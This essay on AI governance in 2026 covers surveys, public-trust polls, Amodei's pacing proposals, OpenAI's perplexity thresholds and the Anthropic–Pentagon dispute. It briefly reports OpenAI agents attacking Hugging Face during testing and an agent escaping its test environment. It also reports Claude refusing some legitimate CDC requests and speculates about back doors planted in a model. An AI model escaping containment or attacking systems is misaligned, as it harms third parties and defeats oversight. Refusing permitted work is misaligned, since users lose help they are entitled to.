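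About 52% of the officials said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 30% said they did. Developers who believe that only builders understand the risks could cite the 52% figure. But the officials were fairly selective about which policies they supported. About 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, while only 24% thought a universal basic income would be a good response to AI. Most thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so their answers are better evidence of the political mood than of how they would vote.

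### Public trust in 2026

Americans' distrust of AI companies barely changed between 2024 and February 2026, while their confidence in the government fell, according to two questions that Pew Research Center (2026) repeated.

| How much confidence Americans have | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | |
| A great deal or quite a bit | 8% | 8% |
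| Some | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much or none | 59% | 59% |
| **In the US government to regulate AI effectively** | | |
| A great deal or quite a bit | 7% | 5% |
| Some | 22% | 20% |
| Not too much or none | 62% | 67% |

Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend partly on who runs the government. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it to do so. By 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats were the more sceptical party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A developer who cites distrust of government as a reason for self-governance may therefore be citing people's dislike of a particular president, and people have little trust in the companies either.

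Other American polls found attitudes worsening. Gallup (2026) reported that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. In the same poll, 31% did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it fell. This complicates Thierer's argument that society can reject a technology without a law, since people may keep using a product they distrust because it is useful or because their employer expects them to.

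British polls show public support for outside control of AI companies. In a survey Euronews (2026) covered in May, 66% of the public wanted tighter regulation of AI firms. When YouGov asked Britons how to prevent an AI system from going rogue, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage, 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing, and 42% wanted independent audits before release. Only about a quarter favoured self-regulation and voluntary codes. In every age group, more than half put the main blame for such an incident on the AI company, and far fewer blamed individual researchers or engineers.

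The wording of some polls makes outside control easy to support. In another British survey, reported by DIGIT, more than 75% said that government or independent regulators should oversee AI safety "rather than private companies alone". Even people who want companies and regulators to share the work could agree with that. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide the technology's course. International scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a close second, with companies well behind. The institute has an interest in that result, but the researchers surveyed in 2019 also trusted international and scientific organisations most.

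### Who answered the surveys

Most of the researchers invited to take these surveys did not reply. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed were about 4.3% of the number invited. Dreksler and colleagues got answers from 6.2% of the researchers who received their email, although they offered $50. By contrast, about two-thirds of the academic staff in the participating sections voted in the 1945 poll of Chicago's atomic scientists.

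A low response rate distorts a survey's result only if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't, which may well be the case. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to an earlier survey of AI researchers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guessed that such surveys attract more junior people and those keen to be heard. Dreksler and colleagues reduced one form of this problem by not mentioning in their invitation that the survey was about subjective experience. The problem is worse with open letters, such as the one AI company staff signed in 2026, because people who disagree have no way to be counted.

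The mix of employers in a sample can also change a result even if nobody's opinion changes. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts lacked confidence in companies. With the same split, a sample of 80% university experts and 20% company experts would give an overall figure of 55.8%, a majority. Reversing the proportions would lower it to 43.2%. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Pew did not weight its experts' answers, because nobody has reliable figures on who makes up the profession.

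Researchers' answers cannot stand in for founders' answers. Most of the researchers do not run a company, answer to investors or decide when to release a product. Researchers employed by companies also differ from academics on some questions, including whether the public worries too much about AI's risks. Tech Brew (2025) reported the UCL team's complaint that a few powerful people were drowning out the range of opinion among researchers. If the team is right, it would also be wrong to attribute researchers' opinions to Altman or Amodei.

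The 2017 survey of founders does not fill the gap, because it asked nothing about advanced AI and most of its respondents ran much smaller companies. Dreksler and her co-authors recommend surveying the people who develop frontier AI. That could work for engineers, but so few companies lead the field that a survey of their founders would have too few respondents for meaningful percentages. It would also be hard to keep the founders' answers anonymous, so they might repeat what they had already said in public.

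## AI leaders ask for limits on their own work, 2026

In 2026 several heads of leading AI companies wrote publicly about what should happen to their technology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote the most. In January he mainly described dangers, and by November he wanted a law that would slow his own company.

### From disclosure to blocking a release

Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is largely about what powerful AI might do. A hostile summary, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, lists the dangers he describes, including biological weapons (his greatest worry), huge cyberattacks, swarms of armed drones and a worldwide dictatorship that watches everyone. According to To Vima, he also suggested that training AI on stories about machines that rebel might lead it to rebel. He was cautious about policy; Lawfare notes that he wanted researchers to look honestly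 for evidence of danger, accepting that they might find there was none, and wanted regulation to spare smaller companies. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers of AI had become clear enough to regulate, mainly because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown how much AI could threaten computer security. He explained that he had earlier supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 because nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the dangers would take. Citing the Collingridge dilemma, he warned that a law written too early might create pointless work and miss the real risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety framework, and that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter may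 well take up 95% of the effort.

With the essay, Anthropic published a proposed law modelled on aircraft safety. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and the law would include safeguards against political favouritism.

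This was close to the licensing Altman had requested in 2023 and to the "prior approval" he had called disastrous in 2025. His own statement of April 2026, *Our principles*, was more general. Altman (2026) wrote that a good outcome was not guaranteed and worried that power could end up with a small group.

Anthropic's position looked weaker after Politico obtained a confidential draft in October of a bill that the company was promoting to Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* explains that the government could have stopped a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Suppose testers found that a model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and estimated that the worst attack would kill ten people and cost $200 million. The draft would have let its developer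 release the model. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that AI safety campaigners said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

One good reason for a high threshold is that it makes it harder for officials to block a model out of political spite. But the June essay had referred to "unacceptable risks" without any indication of how many deaths that meant. The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public.

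### The staff letter

Anthropic was also concerned in June that if AI does more of the work of building better AI, each model could help produce the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before. Anthropic said it had not reached recursive self-improvement, but suggested a global arrangement for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles.

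On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a similar request, and the number of signatories later rose to 1,171. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to slow automated AI development on purpose. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a Google vice-president responsible for AI safety. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

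The letter explains why companies might want a restraint they will not adopt alone. Each is under pressure not to slow down while the others continue. The chemical firms had the same free-rider problem, but a firm that left Responsible Care saved some money, while an AI company that keeps going might win the whole market.

Seventy-six people added personal comments, and some employees' comments expressed much more worry than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities, called the recent pace a shock. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, feared that safety measures would fall behind. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got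 involved. These fears are not confined to executives with a company to promote, though the comments do not show how common they are.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing the growth of AI capabilities now so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing, and distinguished it from halting training or technical progress. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during testing, which showed him what a group of AI agents could do without being asked.

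Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take lasting control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not show how he arrived at that timeframe. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that capabilities are growing faster than developers' ability to control them, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence for that.

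He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside examiners continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because of antitrust law.
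3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

Embedded evaluators make the later steps easier to enforce. An ordinary outside tester receives a finished model, often shortly before its release, and can report only on how it behaves. An embedded evaluator could also see how the company trained it, whether staff reported an incident, and whether a promised delay took place. Without such evaluators, a company that agreed to slow down would have to trust its competitors' word, as Joliot would have had to trust laboratories in three other countries.

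### Would a pause in 2023 have been pointless?

Amodei defended his timing by arguing that earlier proposals to slow AI "made little sense" because developers could have done little with the extra time. He wrote that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" for research into what goes wrong, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

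The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Under the proposal, companies and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. Developers would also work with policymakers on new regulators, a system for tracking large amounts of computing power, and liability for harm. If companies would not agree to a pause, governments would impose one.

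Researchers could have studied most of that without a more capable model. In 2024 Amodei argued against prescriptive laws partly because the science of testing was so new, and in June 2026 he complained that the government's early actions were at least a year behind the technology. Six months of work on tests and institutions in 2023 might have reduced both problems.

He gives a reasonable reply in his June essay, recalling how hard it was to persuade policymakers and companies to act before the dangers were visible. Legislators might have done nothing during a pause. Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated pausing* that would have made idle time less likely, because each pause would begin with a specific problem to fix. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities and pause only when one failed. Other developers would then pause related work, and everyone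 would resume once adequate precautions were in place.

Amodei's claim is therefore convincing about laboratory alignment research and much less so about governance. It also suits him that the right time to slow down came after Anthropic had caught up with its rivals, though this does not make his two reasons false. Recursive self-improvement and attacks by AI agents were speculative in 2023 but no longer were by 2026.

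### Five principles and a two-week wait

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He wanted the law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and strongly agrees. These positions are a partial answer to the charge that Anthropic wants a mild federal law to escape stricter ones.

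The newest idea, the speed limit, would require a company that has finished a new frontier model to wait before using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic had adopted only 14 days for itself.

The length of the wait would matter most if the cycle became very fast. If AI could instantly design and train its successor on its own, and each model had to wait out the full period before building the next, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Training a model currently takes months, so a two-week wait may barely slow Anthropic down. It does establish the rule inside the company, where evaluators can see whether staff follow it. But if the cycle did become that fast, 26 generations a year would be far too many for anyone to examine properly.

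Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a report that the company wanted the time to improve its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

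Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". It may be for a company in close competition, but it is much shorter than the year or two he had hoped to gain in September, which only an agreement or a law could produce. He still rejected stopping altogether, which he thought was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

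Amodei expects Anthropic's example to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will please Anthropic. The approach also works best when Anthropic is ahead, and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. By November, at least the idea of embedded evaluators had spread, and Amodei could point to a White House accord that favoured similar steps.

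### OpenAI proposes thresholds

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

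OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that proposal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

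Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

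A perplexity threshold would be easier to enforce than words such as "severe" in companies' safety frameworks, because perplexity is a single number that companies can calculate before release. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it up the same way, and a model trained on that text would get a misleadingly good score. Perplexity is also a poor measure of what a model can do after further training, or when hundreds of copies work together with internet access. The threshold would therefore need to be combined with other tests, particularly since the Hugging Face attack involved a group of agents.

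OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's position a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since critics can hold OpenAI to a published measure and a commitment to thresholds. But OpenAI's newer post proposes weaker enforcement than Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did in 2023, when they called for an international authority with the power to inspect and impose restrictions.

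| Proposal in 2026 | What it would restrict | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Release of models with unacceptable risks in four areas | Outside testers, with a government power to block |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to slow automated AI development later | Left open |
| Amodei, September | The rate at which capabilities grow | Embedded evaluators, then governments |
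| Amodei, November | Among other things, using a new model to build the next | Auditors and embedded evaluators, under a federal law |
| OpenAI, November | Capability relative to people, in steps | Left open |

### The charge of regulatory capture

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, the company was supporting a disclosure law that placed little burden on it. Its newer proposals would burden it more, but they could also benefit it more because it is already ahead. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) observes that a pause is convenient for a business earning billions of dollars, because its revenue would continue while competitors stopped advancing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in June, the same month the essay appeared.

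Like SB 53, Anthropic's June proposal exempts start-ups, which fall below its threshold for computing power. But how a limit affects competition among the largest companies depends on the kind of limit.

Suppose one company's models score 100 on a capability measure, a rival's score 90, and both gain two points a month. If a law halves everyone's speed, the leader stays ten points ahead. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 106, the leader reaches it in three months and has to wait, and the rival catches up five months later. A company that wanted to protect its lead would prefer the first law. A uniform waiting period is closer to the first law, and OpenAI's thresholds are closer to the ceiling. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that its proposals all benefit Anthropic. If he is right about who is ahead, each company has proposed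 the type of limit that suits its position.

That could be a coincidence, and OpenAI could pass a threshold early by showing that it had better safeguards. Anthropic's own delay also suggests that it was not only protecting its lead. In the example, a leader that stopped for six weeks while its rival carried on would lose three of its ten points. A company interested only in its lead would not do that unless it expected to gain something else, such as influence over the law or customers' confidence.

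### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

Karpf, who studies technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere. But he argues that good intentions give way to commercial ones, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He also thinks the evaluators will fail unless the state backs them. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but Karpf replies that banks accept them only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

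Karpf's most specific argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills and data, working in the same office for a fifth of the salary, will eventually apply for a job there. If the AI industry's backers pay evaluators as much as the industry pays its own staff, the evaluators depend on those backers. Karpf compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

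Nuclear power supports Karpf's general point, since INPO changed little at Peach Bottom until the federal regulator stepped in. But Enron is an awkward example for him, because American law already required large listed companies to hire an outside auditor. Arthur Andersen's audits still failed, partly because Enron chose and paid the firm. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore have to specify who selects and pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

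Amodei can fairly answer that he asked governments to require evaluators from the start and included them in the law he outlined in November. Anthropic has also begun working with some evaluators. Legislators could learn from this early work what access an evaluator needs, much as NIH could adopt what the Asilomar statement proposed. If no law follows, Karpf's prediction about pay and dependence seems likely to come true.

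Karpf also wants regulators to use their existing powers. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies responsible for harm. Amodei agrees that liability should remain but thinks it is not enough alone. He is surely right about catastrophes, since no company could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

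### Too little, or aimed at the wrong target?

Mowshowitz shares Amodei's fears but thinks his remedies are far too weak. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. If even the best company's precautions are "woefully inadequate", copying them will not make the industry safe. He also objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful engineering can make the risks very small. The rest of the plan depends on that assertion, because if it is false, pacing only delays the disaster instead of buying time to finish the work.

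In June, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share AI chips among themselves and deny them to rivals. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that dangers of the size he describes do not stop at a coalition's borders. It proposes a United Nations process on verifying what developers do, and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This proposal is closer than Amodei's to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, and it faces the difficulty that defeated that plan, because the countries with the most advanced systems would have to accept outside control of them. Amodei's approach is also difficult, because China has little reason to slow down for a coalition that is trying to deny it chips.

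Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the focus on models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November. They accept that AI will be transformative and may automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. They expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, so they put institutional reform first and want society to withstand harm better. On this view, a country might gain more from fixing weak computer systems in its hospitals and power companies than from delaying a model by six weeks.

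The two approaches can work together, since institutions also need time, and Amodei lists public deliberation among the uses of a slower pace. They conflict over what is urgent. Organisations take years to adopt AI, which supports Kapoor and his co-authors' view of jobs and public services. But the pace of institutional change offers little protection against dangers like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing and did not need any organisation to adopt them.

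### Conduct that would separate sincere from strategic calls

A useful test has to be something that a merely strategic company would avoid. A unilateral delay comes closer to meeting that standard than writing essays or supporting a law that may never pass, neither of which qualifies. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". But even a company with no interest in pacing might have stopped to find the cause of such an embarrassing failure. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence because no comparable accident of its own forced it.

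Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, although the announcement may not have caused the rise. If restraint raises a company's value, a strategic firm would choose it too. A delay would be stronger evidence of sincerity if it continued after a rival had released a better model and customers had begun to leave.

Another test of a company's sincerity is whether it privately asks legislators for roughly what it asks for in public. The leaked bill counts against Anthropic on this test, though the promised revision could show whether the high threshold was a drafting choice or the company's real position. OpenAI has not yet put its thresholds into a bill. Support for limits that hurt a company's own position, such as a ceiling it would reach before its competitors, would also be evidence of sincerity.

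Outside evaluation is perhaps the clearest test of a company's willingness to accept limits, because the company can give up control over its evaluators today. It could let someone else choose them, guarantee their funding for several years, and allow them to publish without permission. Anthropic has said it will delay its next model by at least six weeks to wait for better safeguards. If those safeguards are not ready in January, independent evaluators could say so, and Anthropic would have to decide in public whether to start training anyway.

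## How the US government answered AI developers, 2026

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, the US government punished Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models. In June it made the company withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. In September President Trump signed an accord that left AI companies to police themselves.

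### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they accepted terms that let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's decision. The Pentagon at first saw no security risk in these terms. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

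That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He also repeated the claim that law lags behind technology, arguing that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

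Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers and that they would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

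Amodei refused on 26 February, while accepting that the military, not companies, makes military decisions. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later retreated from this, telling the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

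Anthropic told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It could have avoided that risk by dropping two clauses that it had no technical means of enforcing. Keeping them is better evidence of conviction than an essay, even though dropping them would also have upset some of its staff.

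### Is a developer's influence a danger in itself?

Congress gave the Pentagon power over supply-chain risks in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies might sabotage military computer systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, applied the idea to Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. In his view, Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk.

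A developer can influence a model in ways that a customer cannot easily see. For example, a company that dislikes drone strikes could train its next model to be slightly worse at identifying targets. The model might pass the usual tests, and officers might discover the problem only in combat. Training can also hinder an agency unintentionally. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

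On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The company had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, or alter or shut down a model in use. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, mainly because of the company's public criticism. The judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

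A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

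Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design, so it is much easier to apply to an American company that openly disagrees with its customer. The appeals court was also more deferential. In April it had refused to suspend the designation, because it gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. Its September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

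The California judge's reasoning is more convincing about models already in use, since a developer cannot sabotage a model it has no access to. The appeals court's worry about design is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss things. But that worry applies to every AI developer, including those that agree to all lawful uses, since the Pentagon cannot fully inspect how any of them trains its models. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports a simpler remedy from Anthropic's lawyer, which is that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. Punishing the company that put its limits in a contract may teach other developers to hide their own reservations.

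Others in the industry also felt threatened. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four technology trade associations. OpenAI, meanwhile, had signed its own agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone, but it changed its approach after Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), one of the order's two main parts concerns the government's own cybersecurity, and the other asks developers to show the government their most capable models early.

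According to IAPS, a think tank, the order's voluntary framework would let officials judge whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", use it for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, and Just Security pointed out that it could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, published on the same site, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) praised the framework's design but criticised the failure to make it mandatory, since a developer with something to hide could stay out.

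Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release anyway by applying export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad and can also cover sharing it with foreigners inside the country. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the directive as barring access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside" the United States. An online service cannot readily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners works much like a ban on everyone. Anthropic took both models offline until 1 July.

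On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI did not want government control over early access to become the normal way of releasing models, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a full release.

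#### Why critics call it licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues this at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, where he works. He writes that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it.

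A licensing rule requires someone to get permission before acting and penalises them for going ahead without it. The June order set up a way for companies to consult the government. The action against Anthropic showed what might happen to a company that displeased the government, and two weeks later OpenAI waited for approval. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank well to the right of Conner's, reached the same conclusion in June.

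The record includes only one forced withdrawal and one delayed launch, and OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. Conner also accepts that the government may have had good reason to restrict Mythos. But a company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the requirements and appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump in September to publish it, and The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing. Outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers.

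This secrecy makes political abuse harder to detect. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, perhaps over what a model is allowed to output. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election. Neither offers evidence that such abuse has happened.

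In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism. The government then used such a power on the company without those safeguards. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some others in the industry, who had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

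### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September several AI executives were publicly asking for regulation, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, according to the headline of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On 29 September Trump invited technology leaders to the White House and signed a short accord with six of them: Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord's title uses "super intelligence" because Trump prefers that term. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

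Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not break into other systems.
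2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

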